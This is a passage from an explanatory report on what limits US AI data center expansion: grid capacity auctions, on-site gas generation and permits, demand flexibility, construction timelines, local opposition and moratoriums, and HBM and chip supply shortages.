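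The shortage is visible in PJM's auctions, in which PJM pays power plants in advance to be available in a future year. For the year that starts in mid-2028, PJM (2026) secured 149,182 MW, which is 6,831 MW (about 4%) less than it needs to keep shortages to one event in ten years. The price hit its legal cap of $325 per megawatt per day, yet new plants and upgrades contributed only 525 MW. The previous auction fell short by 6,517 MW, and these are the only two in PJM's history in which the whole region missed its target.

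PJM says a shortfall means thinner reserves and more risk, but not necessarily blackouts. The consultancy Synapse modeled a range of scenarios for the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission. In the worst, supply would fall short on more than 13 days a year, over 100 times PJM's standard, as DiGangi (2026) reported in *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues*.

A site can also lack a large enough grid connection even when its region has plenty of power. xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid when it opened in 2024, because the local equipment could not deliver more.

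### Building a power plant on site

xAI solved that problem with gas turbines. It installed 422 MW of them at Colossus 1, with a plan to keep them as backup once the utility had finished its upgrades. Other companies have followed. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, count 75 GW of binding orders for on-site equipment for AI, of which about 20 GW came in the second quarter of 2026 alone.

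Far less on-site generating capacity is running than is planned. Holbrook and colleagues expect on-site plants to power about 3 GW of US IT capacity by the end of 2026. The International Energy Agency, which tracks such projects by satellite, also finds that many are at an early stage (*Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*).

A power plant for a site with 1 GW of IT power typically costs about $5 billion, so a developer needs far more capital upfront than for a grid connection. Lenders want a signed customer first, the customer wants a credible schedule, and the developer can't offer that schedule without paying deposits on equipment.

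Gas turbines are the hardest equipment to get. Utilities want them too, and manufacturers' first open delivery slots are now after 2030. Buyers can get a turbine sooner by taking over another customer's order. In the clearest public example, the buyer paid 16% more than the original fixed price, or 46% more with all costs included.

Most new orders are now for reciprocating engines, which work like very large truck engines. Utilities seldom buy them. One manufacturer, INNIO, made 3.5 GW of engines in 2025 and plans to nearly triple its yearly output, to about 10 GW, by 2030. OpenAI's site in Shackelford County, Texas, has 1.4 GW of IT power and will use more than 500 INNIO engines of 4.25 MW each, which together can generate at least 2.1 GW. The facility needs 1.7 to 2.0 GW at a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, so the extra capacity gives some cover for breakdowns and maintenance.

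A gas plant also needs an air permit. Federal rules generally require a full review, which can add years, for a simple gas turbine plant that could emit more than 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides. Holbrook and colleagues use an emission rate of 0.10 grams per kilowatt-hour as an example:

**250,000 kW × 8,760 hours × 0.10 g ≈ 219 metric tons, or 241 US tons**

At that rate, a plant running all year reaches the limit at about 259 MW, and a gigawatt plant would emit nearly four times the limit. The choice of state also matters. The power plant for Colossus 2 is just across the state line from the data center, in Mississippi, and that state let the turbines run for up to a year without an air permit as "temporary" units. Mississippi approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant in March 2026, and opponents are challenging the earlier exemption in federal court.

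Oracle's Project Jupiter, a site for OpenAI in New Mexico, shows how these steps can delay one another. The developer first proposed two turbine plants, one with emissions capped at 248.9 tons a year. State officials doubted that they could enforce a cap so close to the limit. After thousands of public comments, the developer withdrew both applications and switched to fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it and would emit about 37 tons. In August 2026 the state's supreme court paused the new permit proceedings. The gas pipeline was due that month but had no approved route. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027.

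A data center without a grid connection also has to keep its own power supply reliable. The average US grid connection has power about 99.93% of the time, which means roughly six hours of outages a year. To match that, an off-grid site needs spare generators that sit idle most of the time. Many operators therefore plan to use on-site power only until they can connect to the grid.

### Solar, batteries, existing plants and nuclear power

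Solar panels need no fuel, pipeline or air permit for combustion. The developer Crusoe and the battery company Redwood Materials have run a small solar-powered data center in Sparks, Nevada, since June 2025. It uses 12 MW of panels and 63 megawatt-hours of used car batteries, with the grid as backup. It had power 99.2% of the time over seven months, a rate that would mean about 70 hours of outages in a full year.

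Scaling this up to a steady 1 GW would take at least 4 GW of panels, if they average a quarter of their rated output. Getting through 14 hours without sun would take 14 gigawatt-hours of batteries, more than 200 times as much as Sparks has, and cloudy days would require more. For now, big sites mostly use batteries alongside gas.

A developer can also build a data center next to an existing power plant. In May 2026, Texas regulators approved an arrangement between a 1,099 MW gas plant in Freestone County and a 760 MW data center. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues list about 2.9 GW of such projects in the state. This avoids the wait for a new plant, but it leaves less power for other customers when demand peaks. Texas therefore requires the data center to cut its use or switch to backup power, and the plant to return its full output to the grid within 30 minutes of an order from ERCOT.

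Keeping old coal plants open also helps utilities serve new customers, because they must first replace the capacity of any plant that closes. CSIS sees this as a stopgap, since 70% of the coal fleet is at least 40 years old.

Nuclear power will add little before 2030. The owner of Three Mile Island plans to restart an 835 MW reactor there in 2028 to supply Microsoft, but few other closed reactors are in good enough condition to restart. Upgrades to working reactors could add about 3 GW nationwide. Constellation, the largest US nuclear operator, announced one such project at $800 million for 135 MW, or about $5.9 billion per gigawatt, which is close to the price of an on-site gas plant. *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* (Gayed, 2026), from an investment newsletter, reports that Google agreed a deal with Constellation in October 2026 for 890 MW of new nuclear supply.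 The IEA counts 45 GW of conditional agreements between data center companies and small modular reactor projects, up from 25 GW at the end of 2024, but CSIS doesn't expect those designs to contribute much until the mid-2030s.

### Cutting demand at the peak

Utilities build grids for the busiest hours, which leaves much of the equipment idle the rest of the time. Norris and colleagues at Duke University (2025) estimated how much new demand existing US power systems could serve if the new customers used less electricity in the busiest hours. If those customers cut their annual use by 0.25%, the systems could serve 76 GW of new demand, the figure Ostrovsky cites. With a 0.5% cut, they could serve about 100 GW, according to CFR.

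**0.5% × 8,760 hours ≈ 44 hours at full power**

In the Duke scenario, the data centers cut their power by 25% on average, for about two hours at a time, over about 175 hours a year, rather than shutting down completely for those 44 hours. With cuts of the same depth, the 0.25% case would take about 88 hours. Doubling the curtailment adds only about 24 GW because the first cuts remove the sharpest peaks.

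The estimate assumes that all the new data centers take part and cut their use in exactly the right hours. It also adds up capacity by region, but a region with 5 GW to spare may still have no line or substation that can deliver 1 GW to a particular site. Flexibility therefore helps more with the shortage of power at peak demand than with the shortage of grid connections.

A data center can cut its use of grid power by switching to batteries or generators, or by delaying some of its computing and moving some elsewhere. Operators have been reluctant to do this because cloud customers traditionally expect almost perfect uptime and because idle chips are expensive. Utilities have seldom offered a faster connection in return. PJM wants better evidence from data center companies of how flexible AI work is.

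However, operators have become more tolerant of interruptions. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that Meta targets only 99% uptime at many of its AI data centers, which have no backup generators. That allows 88 hours without power a year, four times the computing time lost in the 0.25% case. The same analysts still doubt that flexibility will spread quickly, given the commercial and regulatory obstacles. Varun Sivaram is more hopeful in his CFR article, but he runs a company that sells software to make data centers' power use flexible.

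Texas has gone furthest in writing flexibility into its rules. Under the Batch Zero process, which took effect in July 2026, ERCOT studies large requests together and limits how much each site may draw from the grid. A site that builds its own generation can be larger than its limit. For example, a 1,000 MW data center might never take more than 100 MW from the grid. A site without generation can connect at full size if it lets ERCOT reduce its power use when lines are overloaded, until the utility builds more lines. ERCOT says that building generation doesn't speed up the connection itself, but it lets more of the site start sooner.

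In a similar move, PJM sought the right to cut power to large customers that hadn't brought matching new generation. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) rejected most of the plan in October 2026 because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). A month later, PJM proposed to study new customers and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

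### Sudden swings in demand

Even a site with enough power can have trouble using it smoothly, because synchronized training makes the racks' power demand rise and fall together, and these swings add up across the site. At Colossus 1, demand moved by 10 to 20 MW several times a second.

A gas turbine can't adjust its fuel as quickly as a data center's demand can change. When demand jumps, the extra energy comes from the spinning shaft of the turbine and its generator, which slows slightly and then speeds up again. On a large grid, thousands of generators share the extra load, so one data center barely affects them. On an isolated site, a few machines have to supply all of it, and the repeated twisting wears out their shafts.

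The swings involve very little energy. Supplying an extra 20 MW for a tenth of a second takes 2 megajoules, or about 0.6 kilowatt-hours. But the equipment that smooths them needs to respond quickly. xAI installed 150 MW of Tesla batteries, whose electronics can react far faster than a turbine. Flywheels and supercapacitors can also smooth the swings, and NVIDIA builds some of the smoothing into its racks. Liberty Energy supplies on-site power to data centers, with battery capacity averaging half the gas capacity across these customers.

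Swings in power demand can also raise emissions, because modern gas turbines run cleanly only above about half of their rated output (35% with upgrades). A pause in training that sharply cuts demand can push them below that level.

There is less experience with fuel cells. They also respond slowly to sudden changes in demand, so their maker, Bloom Energy, pairs them with supercapacitors. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that Project Jupiter would need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, while the largest existing installation has 58 MW.

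At sites without turbines or engines, a short circuit may also fail to trip the circuit breakers, which detect a fault by the surge of current. Engines and turbines can deliver five to ten times their normal current, but batteries, solar panels and fuel cells can deliver only 1.2 to 2 times theirs. The usual remedy is a synchronous condenser, a heavy spinning machine that generates no power but can supply the surge.

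### A year's electricity bill for 1 GW

The argument that power is a minor obstacle starts from its price. Suppose a site draws 1 GW all year and pays $80 per megawatt-hour, an assumed price in the range that large American industrial customers pay:

**1,000 MW × 8,760 hours × $80 ≈ $700 million**

Epoch AI estimates that average draw is 60–80% of capacity, which would put the bill at $420–560 million. At the average household price of $160 per megawatt-hour, the bill for a site at full power would be $1.4 billion.

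In Epoch AI's 10 GW training design, the racks and buildings cost about $24 billion per gigawatt, or $4.8 billion a year over five years without interest. Electricity costs another $700 million per gigawatt each year, about 13% of the total, so doubling its price would raise the cost of running the site by about 13%. If a fully equipped gigawatt went without power for a year, its owner would lose $4.8 billion in hardware value, nearly seven years' worth of electricity. The owner should therefore be willing to pay a lot to get power sooner.

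The $5 billion price of an on-site plant looks modest on the same basis. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that selling access to a leading model can bring in $100 billion a year per gigawatt, which would cover the plant in under three weeks. That figure is exceptionally high, but even a tenth of that revenue would cover the plant in six months.

Developers can pay to get a turbine earlier, as the resale market shows, or buy engines instead, but they can't pay to move to the front of a queue that goes by order of arrival. Money also has a limited effect in PJM's capacity auction. At $325 per megawatt per day, 1 GW of capacity costs $119 million a year, and an AI company could easily pay several times that. But the auction's cap keeps the price from rising that far, and even a higher price couldn't produce a new power plant within two years.

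Other people also pay part of the cost. *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM's independent market monitor links data centers to nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four capacity auctions. Data centers can therefore be expensive for their neighbors even when they are cheap for AI companies, which feeds local opposition.

### Whether power is the bottleneck

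CSIS argued in 2025 that electricity is the tightest constraint on US computing capacity. As evidence, it reports that developers care more about how soon they can get power than about its price, and that hyperscalers couldn't get enough electricity to run all the chips they already had.

*Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, a December 2025 Epoch AI newsletter by Ho, Edelman and colleagues, argues that power is less of a bottleneck than is commonly thought. Ostrovsky gives the main reason, which is that companies able to pay for chips can probably pay for power as well.

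CSIS cites xAI's turbines in Memphis as evidence that grid power is scarce, since xAI accepted much higher costs to avoid the wait, while Ostrovsky cites them as evidence that a determined buyer can get around the scarcity in 122 days. These readings are compatible. Getting power can take up most of a developer's attention and still add only a little to the cost of a site, as long as the workarounds keep working.

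Works in Progress blames the rules for connecting to the grid. It proposes auctioning places in a fast queue and letting power plants connect before grid upgrades are complete if they agree to switch off at peak times. Texas already allows such early connections, and projects get through its queue faster than through any other in the country. Conditions in China also suggest that the limit isn't physical. After touring AI centers there, the technology analyst Rui Ma wrote on X that people "treated energy availability as a given" (Fortune, 2025).

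PJM says its queue for connecting new power plants is no longer the main problem. Projects totaling about 57 GW have finished its studies and signed or been offered a connection agreement, but many have stalled. Since 2020, developers have also canceled signed agreements for about 24 GW, more than half of it gas. PJM blames local permits, supply chains and financing. But PJM has an interest in defending its own process, and plants that should be running today had to enter the queue between 2015 and 2021, under the old rules. Still, the canceled projects show that a faster queue alone wouldn't solve the problem.

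Data center power has grown by 19% a year since 2000 and US grid capacity by 2%, according to a widely quoted comparison from the insurance broker Howden, cited in *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026). The 19% figure is hard to believe for the whole period, since 25 years of such growth would be a 77-fold increase, but it fits recent years. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates that data centers used 1.9% of US electricity in 2018 and 4.4% in 2023. Total electricity use was nearly flat, so data center use grew by about 18% a year.

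The latest news from PJM is harder to interpret. PJM planned a special purchase of 6,800 MW to cover its shortfall, then postponed it in September after FERC approved only part of the plan (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). By November, analysts at the bank Jefferies thought PJM might need as little as 630 MW because utilities had lowered their forecasts of large new customers (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). Consumer advocates and the market monitor then asked PJM to delay its December auction until it takes data centers out of the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

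Lower forecasts could mean that speculative and duplicate requests made the shortage look larger than it was, in which case power limits AI less than it seemed from the auctions. They could also mean that developers have given up on PJM to build their own plants or connect in Texas, in which case limited power has already changed where companies build.

The next two years will test whether data center developers can get around grid limits by spending more. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect US data centers to add 21 GW of demand in 2026, while the grid gains only about 15 GW of effective capacity a year for all its customers. They expect spare capacity nationwide to run out by 2027, and few new gas plants to open before 2028. On-site plants would have to fill the gap, and they suggest these could power more than 40 GW of data centers by 2028. On-site capacity would have to multiply by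 about 3.7 each year to go from 3 GW at the end of 2026 to 40 GW two years later.

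## Land, construction time and local consent

Lack of space rarely limits an AI data center. A gigawatt campus covers a few hundred to a little over a thousand acres, and its main buildings fill only a small part of the site. Epoch AI has measured three sites from satellite images. Related Digital's *Saline Township* gives figures for a fourth, a campus in Michigan for OpenAI and Oracle.

| Site | Whole site | Main buildings | Facility power | MW per acre |
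|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Tennessee | 96 acres | 17 acres (18%) | 300 MW | 3.1 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 865 acres | 89 acres (10%) | 1,180 MW | 1.4 |
| Saline Township, Michigan (under construction) | 250 acres | 38 acres (15%) | 1,400 MW | 5.6 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana (planned) | 2,720 acres | – | 2,480 MW | 0.9 |

(Hyperion's power is its planned IT power multiplied by a peak PUE of 1.2. Saline's is the load that the local utility, DTE, has agreed to supply.)

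The densities in the last column depend heavily on where each site's boundary lies. Oracle (2025) lists the Abilene campus at 1,100 acres, which would lower its density to 1.1 MW per acre. Counting the Saline project's full 575 acres would lower its density from 5.6 to 2.4 MW per acre.

Electrical equipment takes up a large share of the ground outside the halls. A developer's application to DNREC, Delaware's environmental agency, describes 11 two-story buildings with about 6.1 million square feet of floor space, which would cover roughly 70 acres. The five substations and one switching station would cover another 52 acres. Cooling units, generators, roads and stormwater ponds need space too. Data Center Map's *Related Digital Saline Township* lists a generator facility, a warehouse and an office beside the three data halls. The halls account for three-quarters of the 2.2 million square feet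 of building space.

Much of the remaining land on these sites is spare. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, the developer Vantage planned four buildings and their supporting facilities on 672 acres of a 1,900-acre site, according to The Daily Reporter (2025). The developer of a 1.12 GW campus in Georgia wants to add 300 acres so that it can spread the buildings out and disturb less wetland, according to New Project Media's *Cloverleaf Infrastructure proposes 300-acre expansion of 1.12 GW data center campus*, which suggests that the developer is not short of land.

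At 1 MW per acre, 100 GW of new data centers would need 100,000 acres, about 0.004% of the land in the United States.

### Land with power and permission

A usable site needs a high-voltage line or a gas pipeline nearby, fiber, often water, and a local government that allows the project. Few places have all of these. High-voltage lines drew developers to Saline Township's corn and soybean fields, according to Bridge Michigan's *From soybeans to servers*. Some companies now secure grid connections for empty land, then sell or lease it. Developers are still seeking power for about 600 GW of proposed US projects, while projects totaling 183 GW have signed agreements with utilities, according to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn't dying*.

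A single missing permission can delay an entire data center project. The gas pipeline for Project Jupiter, Oracle's site in New Mexico, was supposed to cross state trust land, but the State Land Office refused a right-of-way in March 2026, which forced a new route (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026, *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*). Staff at the federal energy regulator then objected because the state's historic preservation office had not signed off, and in May the regulator opened a full review. In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their date for first power to 2029. A later analysis from the same firm, SemiAnalysis, puts the arrival of gas in spring 2027, so estimates from specialists with access to the filings differ by about two years.

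### How long construction takes

In November 2025, Epoch AI found that large US sites take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power. Epoch AI measures from when satellite images or permits show land clearing to the first evidence that the campus has reached a gigawatt. If there is no direct evidence that a building is running, it assumes the building starts 150 days after the roof is finished, or later if the cooling or power equipment is still missing.

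Much of that range was a forecast, including the one-year figure, which was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2. The site passed 1 GW by June 2026, at most 16 months after crews began clearing land. Abilene was due to reach 1 GW in July 2026 but needed its seventh building to do so. Epoch AI now counts the last two buildings from November. Those buildings belong to a six-building phase that Crusoe (2025) announced in March 2025 and expected to finish in mid-2026, but the phase took about 20 months.

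Those times are close to normal for the industry. Business Report cites the analytics firm SynMax, which puts the median at 18 months from land clearing to completion. Developers first buy the land, arrange power and get permits, and Knuhtsen and colleagues say the whole process can take more than four years from the land purchase.

xAI needed 122 days for the first phase of Colossus 1, which it installed in an existing warehouse instead of building a new shell. The first 100,000 H100s also needed only about 145 MW of IT power. The project shows how fast a company can install power, cooling and chips in an existing building, but it's a poor guide to how long it takes to build a gigawatt campus from bare ground.

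### What speeds construction up and what slows it down

Repeating a building design saves construction time. Abilene has eight buildings of about the same capacity, and Crusoe worked on six of them in parallel. Amazon also uses a standard building design. Meta put some of Prometheus's chips in temporary structures, which go up faster than permanent halls.

Experienced companies order transformers and switchgear while they are still scoping a project. They also buy prefabricated power or cooling units, which a factory assembles and tests, so the site needs fewer electricians and pipefitters. Labor is a constraint at this scale. Oracle reported more than 6,400 construction workers at Abilene, and companies there have paid inflated wages and housed workers on site.

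Late deliveries can delay even prefabricated data centers. In March 2025, the developer DataOne planned to finish the first 50 MW of a New Jersey site for the cloud company Nebius in four months, using precast walls and prefabricated equipment. Late suppliers stretched the schedule to six months. The shell went up very quickly, but installing the electrical and cooling equipment took much longer, and satellite images from mid-December still showed chillers missing for half the building. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the 50 MW took 10 or 11 months. That is very fast by industry standards, but only about 25 MW was running at the end of 2025, instead of the promised 100 MW.

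Most critical electrical equipment takes more than a year to arrive. One small transformer part, the bushing for a tap changer, now has a quoted wait of three to five years, and the transformer can't ship without it. Buyers pay in advance to hold a place in the queue, which favors the richest companies.

Changes in chip design also cause delays. Core Scientific, which was converting a site in Denton, Texas, for the cloud company CoreWeave, blamed part of its delay on redesigning the infrastructure for GB200 racks. It also reported problems with permits and weather, and Knuhtsen and colleagues suspect that a transformer exploded.

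Microsoft's Wisconsin campus is a larger example. Microsoft paused the second phase in January 2025, saying it wanted to review the project's scope and how changes in technology might affect the design. Engineering may not have been the only reason. *Microsoft's Datacenter Freeze* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Barkin, 2025) describes a 1.5 GW slowdown in the company's own construction around that time, along with canceled leases elsewhere. Work has since resumed, but Epoch AI's expected completion date has slipped from September 2027 to May 2028.

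### Why neighbors object

Public opinion in the US turned strongly against nearby data centers in 2026. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that in March, 71% of adults opposed having one in their area, and 48% of all adults were strongly opposed. In the same survey, 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant.

Half of the opponents mentioned the use of resources, with 18% naming water and 18% energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About a fifth worried about traffic, crowding or other effects on local life, and a similar share about costs such as higher utility bills. Only a minority mentioned concerns about AI itself.

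A Pew survey from January asked about particular effects. Gramlich, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas*, report these shares of all adults:

| Effect on | Mostly bad | Mostly good |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 4% |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 6% |
| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 6% |
| Local jobs | 15% | 25% |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 23% |

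A quarter of Pew's respondents had heard nothing about data centers. Among those who had heard a lot, 67% thought data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. This difference may be partly because critics follow the subject more closely.

Opposition seems to have kept growing after the spring. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) found that it rose from 49% in March to 61% in June and July. Gallup's March figure was 22 points higher than Annenberg's, so the trend within a survey is more informative than its exact level.

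The concern about electricity bills has some support. Korolov (2026), in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*, reports that researchers at four universities project data centers will raise average US electricity costs by 6% to 29% by 2030, and by as much as 57% in some states. The wide range mostly reflects how much the increase depends on who pays for new power plants and lines.

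How much water a site uses depends on its cooling system. Evaporating a liter of water removes about 2.45 megajoules of heat, so a site that removed 1 GW of heat by evaporation alone would use 35 million liters a day, about as much as 30,000 American households. A closed loop with dry coolers uses almost no water. Related Digital says the Saline site will use about as much water each day as an office building. But dry coolers need many large fans, and fans running outdoors day and night are a main source of the noise that neighbors complain about.

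In Memphis, much of the anger over data centers is about air pollution. xAI ran gas turbines at Colossus 1 while it waited for a larger grid connection. Turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. At a rate of 0.10 grams per kilowatt-hour, the site's 422 MW of turbines would emit about 400 US tons in a year of constant use. Actual emissions depend on the pollution controls and how much the turbines run, so this figure only indicates scale. In the fall of 2026, the city chose a short pause on new data centers over a proposed one-year moratorium (BDC Network, *Memphis opts for short-term data center pause instead of one-year moratorium*, 2026).

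### Moratoriums, lawsuits and canceled projects

A moratorium is a temporary freeze on permits, usually to give officials time to write rules. *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy* (Hunter, 2026) reports that by early November 2026, a research lab affiliated with the University of Virginia had reviewed more than 300 local moratoriums in force across 45 states. Their most common length is one year. The lab counted 73 new moratoriums in June, 66 in July, 57 in August and 28 in September, so the monthly number may have peaked. A law that President Trump signed on December 3 speeds up federal permits for infrastructure, but data centers typically don't need those permits, so state and local governments still make most decisions about data centers.

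On July 14, New York became the first state with a statewide data center moratorium, which stops new projects of more than 50 MW (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026). At the time, more than 12 GW of large projects there, including data centers, were seeking grid connections (Data Center Watch, 2026). A stricter bill is now on its way to the governor (Dalban, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*, 2026). Maine's legislature passed a ban in the spring, but the governor vetoed it.

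Texas matters far more for total capacity. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott halted new data center connections to the state's main grid until its operator, ERCOT, had audited the projects. The research firm BNEF warned that this could delay 49.8 GW and cost developers up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). The order didn't make clear whether a project could go ahead once its own audit was done (Jones Day, 2026, *Texas pauses data center approvals for statewide audit*). ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*). By mid-November, state environmental regulators were reviewing data center permits again (Rains, 2026, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*).

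A local government's refusal doesn't always stop a data center. Saline Township's board voted 4–1 against rezoning farmland for a data center. The developer and the landowner sued, and the township settled, as Gander Newsroom's *Whitmer* (2025) recounts. Saline Summit's *Saline Township Major Data Center Project to Proceed* explains that the township faced high legal costs and might have lost the case. The settlement limits water use and protects about 200 acres of open space and farmland. By April 2026, major construction was under way.

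Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition to data centers, counted at least 75 US projects worth about $130 billion that were blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026, nearly as much as in all of 2025. It counted 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). These totals include both cancelled projects and those delayed by a few months. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that the research firm Sightline had only nine outright cancellations in its database in February.

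### What supporters offer

Supporters of data centers cite jobs most often. In Gallup's follow-up survey, 55% of them mentioned jobs and 13% mentioned tax revenue. Related Digital promises more than 2,500 union construction jobs at Saline and 450 permanent jobs on site. The construction jobs are temporary, and the permanent ones amount to about one for every 3 MW. The 11-building campus in Delaware is expected to employ about 226 people at first, and its tenants are expected to add more.

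Tax revenue varies a lot with the deal. A development authority in Fulton County, Georgia, expects local governments to collect $198 million over ten years from a Microsoft campus despite a tax break, according to the AJC. The authority earns fees from the tax breaks it approves, so it isn't a neutral source. Saline's developer promises at least $1.6 million a year through 2039 and $8 million for area schools. For comparison, electricity for a site that draws 1 GW all year costs about $700 million.

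Developers also offer to pay for what they use. The Saline project is financing new battery storage, and DTE's other customers should benefit because the data center will cover a share of the grid's fixed costs. Meta is paying to build and run a power plant for one of its sites. Microsoft put $31 million into a water reuse plant in Quincy, Washington, and leases it to the city for $10 a year. Such agreements address the complaint about bills, provided the company keeps paying for as long as the equipment lasts. President Trump has argued that communities that block data centers are giving up "tremendous amounts of money", according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026).

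Some developers publicly promise more than they are legally required to do. Related Digital says it will preserve more than 750 acres at Saline, but the settlement requires only about 200, with 47.5 of them under a conservation easement.

### Less construction, or construction elsewhere

So far, local resistance has probably delayed and moved projects more than it has reduced total construction. The best evidence is a project-by-project audit by SemiAnalysis, reported in Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. About 21 GW of planned capacity is in areas with moratoriums, but the audit found only three projects, totaling about 2.3 GW, that were likely to be late. That is 6% of the 38 GW that SemiAnalysis expected to open in 2027. Most moratoriums were unlikely to delay projects because they covered the wrong place, applied to permits the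 developer already had, or would end before they could cause a delay. Many were in places with no projects, and Maine had less than 5 MW planned.

According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, developers facing local opposition often withdraw before the vote, because a public rejection would give opponents elsewhere something to cite. The developers then try a friendlier county where they already own land, or return with a different design. In the first half of 2026, local fights and other setbacks changed SemiAnalysis's forecast for the year by only about 1% for data centers that hyperscalers build themselves and less than 5% for those they rent.

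This account relies largely on one firm, which sells its data to investors and has publicly mocked rival estimates. The firm describes relocation but doesn't say how many gigawatts have moved. The audit also leaves out the Texas permit pause, potentially the largest restriction. The number of moratoriums is also uncertain. The Virginia lab counted 73 new ones in June, while *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) cites a survey that counted 173.

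Forecasts of total construction differ too much to show an effect of 2 or 3 GW. For 2027, SynMax expects completions in the low 20s of gigawatts, while Davis and Olson quote SemiAnalysis as saying the total could exceed 50 GW. SynMax bases its lower forecast on construction times. Another firm, IIR Energy, expected 37 GW, but by early August 2026 crews had not started clearing land for about 20 GW of that. At the median pace, those projects would open in 2028.

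The same delay means that the moratoriums of 2026 can't have had their full effect yet. A project that would have broken ground that summer would typically have opened in early 2028, so stopping it doesn't reduce the 2027 totals. In September, the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centers, voted to pause new applications, according to a headline in DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. Oregon's governor has asked regulators to pause permits too (DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits*). If restrictions spread among places that have both power and fiber, developers will have fewer places to move their projects, and the effect should start to show in the capacity that opens in 2028.

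## How chip supply and money limit growth

A building with permits and a gigawatt of power does no computing until its owner fills it with chips. An AI chip is itself several pieces of silicon in one package. The logic dies do the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them hold the model's numbers and feed them to the logic. Both sit on an interposer, a slab of silicon with thousands of fine wires that connect them. NVIDIA's Blackwell has two large logic dies and eight HBM stacks, according to Epoch AI, so the scarcest input sets the output:

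**finished chips = the smallest of (logic dies ÷ 2, HBM stacks ÷ 8, packages the factory can assemble)**

With 2 million logic dies but only 6.4 million HBM stacks, NVIDIA could ship 800,000 chips, and 400,000 logic dies would have to wait.

The same rule applies at the data center, where the chips also need CPUs, switches and cables. Some designs need a lot of networking equipment. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 chips with 6,912 optical modules, according to Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes*. That is 18 per chip, so a site with 100,000 chips built this way would need 1.8 million.

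### Supply in late 2026

HBM looks like the tightest input. SK Hynix, which supplies it to NVIDIA, expects the memory shortage to last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Long-term contracts already cover more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. Customers want more than twice as much HBM as the company can ship (Nexithon Technologies, 2026, *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029*), though the "sold out" in that title counts contracts still under negotiation. Of the two other big suppliers, Samsung has sold all its HBM for 2027, and Micron has presold at least $150 billion of memory (Faisal, 2026, *AI Ate the Memory Market*).

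Sellers benefit when buyers fear a shortage, and worried buyers may ask several suppliers for more than they need, much as developers do with grid connections. But SK Hynix's financial results support its claim of a shortage. In the third quarter of 2026, it made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion won. A manufacturer could hardly earn that 80% margin if its customers could buy elsewhere.

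The shortage has also affected chip design. Nexithon Technologies reports that NVIDIA cut the memory bandwidth it specifies for Vera Rubin by 13% so that more of its suppliers' HBM would qualify. This lets NVIDIA ship more chips, but each one reads data from memory more slowly. The slowdown matters most for inference, and measuring compute in H100-equivalents doesn't capture it.

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the logic dies for NVIDIA and most of its rivals, expects its revenue to grow 44% in 2026, according to *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026). *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in October that the gap between supply and demand was still large and customers kept asking for more. Wei could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow.

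TSMC is spending $60–64 billion on new capacity this year, but factories take time to build. It has just added a plant in Tainan for its 3-nanometer process, which NVIDIA uses for Rubin. Volume production there should start in the first half of 2028, according to 张 in *台积电法说会*. A large data center started today would be finished at about the same time. CPUs are also in short supply, and TSMC says demand for those used by AI agents far exceeds supply, according to Eastmoney's *台积电：预计Q4需求持续强劲* (2026).

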